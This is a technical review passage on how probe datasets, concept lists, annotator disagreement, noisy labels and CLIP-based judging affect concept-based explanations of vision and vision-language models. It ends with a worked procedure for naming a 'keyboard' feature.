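Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran what they believe was the first test of how the probe dataset affects explanations of this kind. They studied a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It isn't a VLM, because it learned from scene labels and not from captions. They explained it with two probe datasets in which people had labelled objects and their parts, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103), using three methods:

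- **A linear baseline** predicts the classifier's output from the list of objects in each image. The objects with the largest weights form the explanation.
- **NetDissect** names a neuron after the labelled concept that best overlaps with the image areas where the neuron is most active.
- **TCAV** finds a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a labelled concept.

All three methods gave different results with different probe datasets. The baseline explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. NetDissect gave 60 of the 123 neurons compared very different names depending on the dataset. The table shows five neurons, two of which kept similar names.

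| Neuron | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant |
| 318 | computer | TV |
| 239 | pool table | horse |
| 257 | tent | bus |
| 384 | washer | bicycle |

The neurons' scores for the other dataset's concept usually fell below NetDissect's threshold for a match. This suggests that the two names were not usually both right, although a neuron can respond to two unrelated things. For TCAV, the two directions found for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, although each recognised the concept well in its own dataset.

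Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is the datasets' contents. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and the explanation of "corn field" includes "dog" only with Pascal. Chance may also contribute, since a regression that selects among objects that usually appear together can easily switch from one to another. An investigator can measure the effect of chance by splitting one probe dataset in half and comparing the explanations from the two halves.

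They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. This advice is hard to follow for CLIP, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its data and LAION has no human object labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces human labels with a segmentation model that marks where any chosen word applies in an image. For the strongest activations of another scene classifier, the explanations overlapped slightly better with the active areas when they used the segmentation model's labels (0.079) than when they used human labels (0.070). This doesn't prove that the segmentation model's labels are better, because it and the classifier may confuse the same objects.

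#### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

Explaining a "bathroom" prediction with the concepts "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the classifier recognises those objects and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether that was plausible by training simple classifiers to detect each concept from the features of a standard image network. They scored these classifiers by average precision, adjusted so that scores for rare and common concepts are comparable.

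The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, compared with 37.5% for the scenes. On a dataset of bird species, the median was 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for the species. A fourth method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, using five concepts that all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

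The comparison between scenes and concepts favours the scenes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on fixed features. But features from a network trained on scenes gave similar results, so such networks probably don't represent many of these concepts clearly. An explanation that uses these concepts may be a better description of what bathrooms contain than of how the classifier recognises them.

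#### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked 125 people to use the explanations. Participants saw a photograph and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts it contained. The explanation then used their answers to score four possible scenes. Another group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's output predicted correctly |
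|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When explanations used more concepts, participants took longer and missed more of the concepts, but predicted the model's output no better. Concepts had only a small advantage over examples compared with the variation between participants. When asked how many concepts they would like, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and developers looking for a fault might accept longer explanations.

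### Naming features in vision-language models

For CLIP, researchers often match features to a list of words, which limits the possible explanations much as the labels in a probe dataset do. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) names parts of CLIP's attention heads from the weights alone. This avoids errors caused by missing probe images, but it still needs a word list. One of the four lists the study compares contains the 15,000 most common words and word pairs in LAION-400M's captions, excluding unsafe terms and near-synonyms. Explanations that use this list therefore can't distinguish cherry red from scarlet, or name the parts of CLIP that represent nudity and violence.

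The longest list, ConceptNet, has over 1.3 million entries and gave the closest reconstruction of CLIP's weights. A longer list usually fits better because it offers more words to combine, so a close fit is only weak evidence that the labels are right.

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, found that the choice of word list mattered less. They rebuilt image embeddings as mixtures of word embeddings and measured how accurately the rebuilt embeddings could be used to classify images. With a list drawn from captions of ImageNet pictures, accuracy was 48.0% on ImageNet and 62.7% on a set of food photographs. With a list from LAION captions, it was 47.4% and 61.6%. The gap was large only on a set of flower photographs, where accuracy was 32.1% with the ImageNet list and 25.1% with the LAION list.

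They conclude that their method is robust to the choice of list. The scores support this conclusion for accuracy, but not for the names used in the explanations. The method might describe a photograph with "bridge" when using one list and with "prague" and "river" when using another, and could classify it correctly from either mixture.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes a more direct test of whether a list of concepts is long enough. The test erases every listed concept from the model's representation of an image and checks whether the prediction changes. If many predictions stay the same, the model is using something that isn't on the list.

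#### Resampling the probe images

A neuron's name can also depend on which images are in the probe dataset. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measure this by drawing 100 new datasets from the original, allowing repeated images, and naming the neuron each time. They report the most frequent names that together account for at least 95 of the 100 results. On a vision-only classifier, NetDissect's names were fairly stable. Those from CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP in place of human labels, varied more and included "fostering" and "bibliographic".

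Yan and colleagues also calculate how far a neuron's measured match with a concept could be from the true value. If the measure is AUROC, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of probe images, $\rho$ is the share that show the concept, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a larger error. With 10,000 images and a 5% risk, the margin is 0.045 if 1,000 of them show keyboards, but 0.43 if only ten do. A margin of 0.43 is nearly the whole distance between guessing and a perfect match.

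The reported set is guaranteed to include the right name only if that name was among the candidates, and resampling can't reveal that it was missing. All 100 datasets also reuse the same images, so they don't show how the results would change with a different probe dataset.

#### Names written by language models

Researchers who study generative VLMs often ask a language model to name the features instead of choosing names from a fixed list. The names then depend on what information that model is given. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) studies MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays. The researchers gave the naming model only the text that accompanied each image, because earlier work had questioned how reliably such models read X-rays. The model named 99.5% of 16,384 features, but this figure doesn't measure how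 many names were correct. If a feature responded to a hospital's marker on the film and the text never mentioned markers, the name would describe something else.

Showing the images to the naming model wouldn't remove the problem. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that labels from language models can contain hallucinated objects and counting errors, and can change with the wording of the prompt.

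*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a way to rely less on probe images. The researchers change a feature's activity inside a VLM and have the model describe the result. Feature names based on both this intervention and the images that most activate the feature scored better on four measures. Larger language models also produced better names, so a name's wording still depends partly on the model that writes it.

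### When annotators disagree

People don't always agree on labels either. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Suppose two people check 200 photographs of laptops for a separate keyboard. Both say yes to 30 and both say no to 150, so they agree on 90% of the photographs. Each says yes to 40 in total, or 20%, so by chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. This gives a κ of (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69. The 90% overstates how reliable the labels are because most of the photographs are easy cases with no separate keyboard.

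Girrbach and colleagues had two annotators label the perceived race or ethnicity of people in 648 images from LAION-400M. The annotators agreed with each other at κ = 0.654 and with the automatic classifier at an average of κ = 0.638. If all eight labels (seven groups and "unclear") were used equally often, these values would mean agreement on about 70% and 68% of the images. Each κ has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the difference is negligible.

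The classifier's labels therefore match a person's about as well as another person's do. Its 87.4% accuracy on held-out images is probably too high, like the gender classifier's, because three VLMs had already agreed on those images too. In the human check, people often disagreed about who looked White, Hispanic or Middle Eastern, and about who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian.

An explanation that uses these categories can't be more certain than the labels. Suppose a feature in CLIP matches one annotator's "Middle Eastern" labels perfectly. If a second annotator disagrees on three in ten images, the feature will match the second set of labels much less well, and no calculation on the model can be used to determine which annotator was right. More images would reduce sampling error but wouldn't resolve where the category's boundary is. The same uncertainty applies to dataset-wide statistics,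 such as how often crime-related captions accompany images of people labelled Middle Eastern.

### Errors in human-written explanations

Researchers use datasets of human-written explanations to train and judge models that explain their answers. One of the largest, e-SNLI-VE, began with labels from people who had never seen the images. Annotators for an earlier text dataset, SNLI, had read a photograph's caption and written sentences that were definitely true, possibly true ("neutral") or definitely false. SNLI-VE, which e-SNLI-VE builds on, replaced the captions with the photographs and kept the labels.

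This made many neutral labels wrong, because a photograph usually shows more than its caption mentions. Given the caption "a man works on his laptop", the sentence "he has a separate keyboard" is neutral, but the photograph may show whether he does. The matching explanation, that a man with a laptop might not have a separate keyboard, is then wrong too.

In 2020, Do, Camburu and colleagues had people relabel the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets, since that class had the highest error rate. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, who introduced the e-ViL benchmark in 2021, filtered the much larger training set automatically, using each photograph's other captions to find neutral labels that were probably wrong. This method can't find an error about a detail that none of the captions mention.

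Label errors also affect how e-ViL scores explanations, because human judges rate an explanation only if the model's answer matches the label. If the label is wrong, an explanation for the correct answer gets no credit, while an explanation for the answer that matches the label may be rated.

#### Noisy labels in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as "black wings", and then calculates its answer from those concepts alone. The predicted concepts serve as the explanation, so its quality is limited by the labels used to train the model on each concept.

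The best-known example uses photographs of birds whose original labels were noisy. Its developers corrected the labels by majority vote within each species, so if most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", all of them got it. This removes many random mistakes, but it also adds the label to photographs where the wings are hidden. The model can then learn to predict black wings whenever it recognises a crow, whereas the explanation is supposed to show the model using the wings to recognise the crow.

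*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that even moderate label noise made models less accurate, their concepts less interpretable, and their answers harder for people to fix by correcting a concept. A small group of concepts accounted for most of the lost accuracy. The study proposes having people correct only the concepts about which the model is least certain, which takes much less work than checking them all. This check would miss a concept that the model has learned wrongly but predicts with confidence.

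### CLIP similarity as a judge

Many researchers avoid human labels by using CLIP similarity to decide whether a word or sentence fits an image. Any weakness that CLIP acquired from its training captions then affects the decision. For example, CLIP largely ignores negation, so its similarity score is a poor test of whether "a desk with no separate keyboard" correctly describes an image. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) uses CLIP both to filter the candidate concepts for each class and to locate them in images. If CLIP can't recognise a concept, both steps may fail in the same way, so the second isn't an independent check on the first.

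*Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (Zur, Kreiss and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP as a judge of text for people who can't see the image. The paper distinguishes a description, which is meant to replace an image, from a caption, which adds information to it. For one photograph, the description mentions a guitarist and his electric guitar, while the caption gives his name, the venue and the date. Both fit the photograph, but a blind reader can learn what it looks like only from the description.

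The researchers used Concadia, a dataset of 96,918 images that each have a description and a caption. CLIP scored the description higher than the caption 49.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. They also compared CLIP's scores with ratings by blind and low-vision people, who had judged image descriptions in the context of an article. The correlation was 0.08 for overall quality and 0.10 for how well the text helped them picture the image.

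Zur and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on Concadia to prefer descriptions. The best versions did so about 90% of the time, and the correlation between CLIP's scores and blind and low-vision people's overall ratings rose to between 0.20 and 0.29, depending on the training method. CLIP's original scores were therefore poor partly because its training had never separated the two purposes. But even a correlation of 0.29 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in ratings. One fine-tuning method that changed all of CLIP's weights also reduced its score on a standard recognition test from 61.5% to 30.9%.

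An explanation of a model's behaviour has to describe what a feature responds to, because the reader usually can't see it. A high CLIP score shows only that a name is associated with the images. For example, "prague" would be associated with images of the city's bridges, even though the name doesn't tell the reader that the images show bridges.

### Choosing labels for the keyboard feature

To name the feature behind the false keyboard, an investigator could proceed as follows:

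1. **Write the labelling rule first.** It should state whether a laptop's built-in keys count as a keyboard, and the explanation should repeat the rule.
2. **Allow "unclear".** If the edge of the photograph cuts off a dark strip on the desk, a forced yes or no would record a guess as a fact. The share of unclear images also belongs in the report.
3. **Have two people label the same sample.** The investigator should report κ along with the kinds of image on which they disagreed. If most disagreements concern tablets with attached keys, the rule needs another line.
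4. **Offer rival names.** The list should include "laptop", "rows of keys", "piano" and "calculator" as well as "keyboard".
5. **Use two probe datasets.** One should resemble the model's training images, and the other should separate the rival names, for example with pianos, calculators and keyboards photographed away from desks.

If the investigator names the feature "keyboard" based on the office photographs and "rows of keys" based on the second set, they should report both names. The narrower name would be justified only if the feature stayed inactive on the pianos and calculators.
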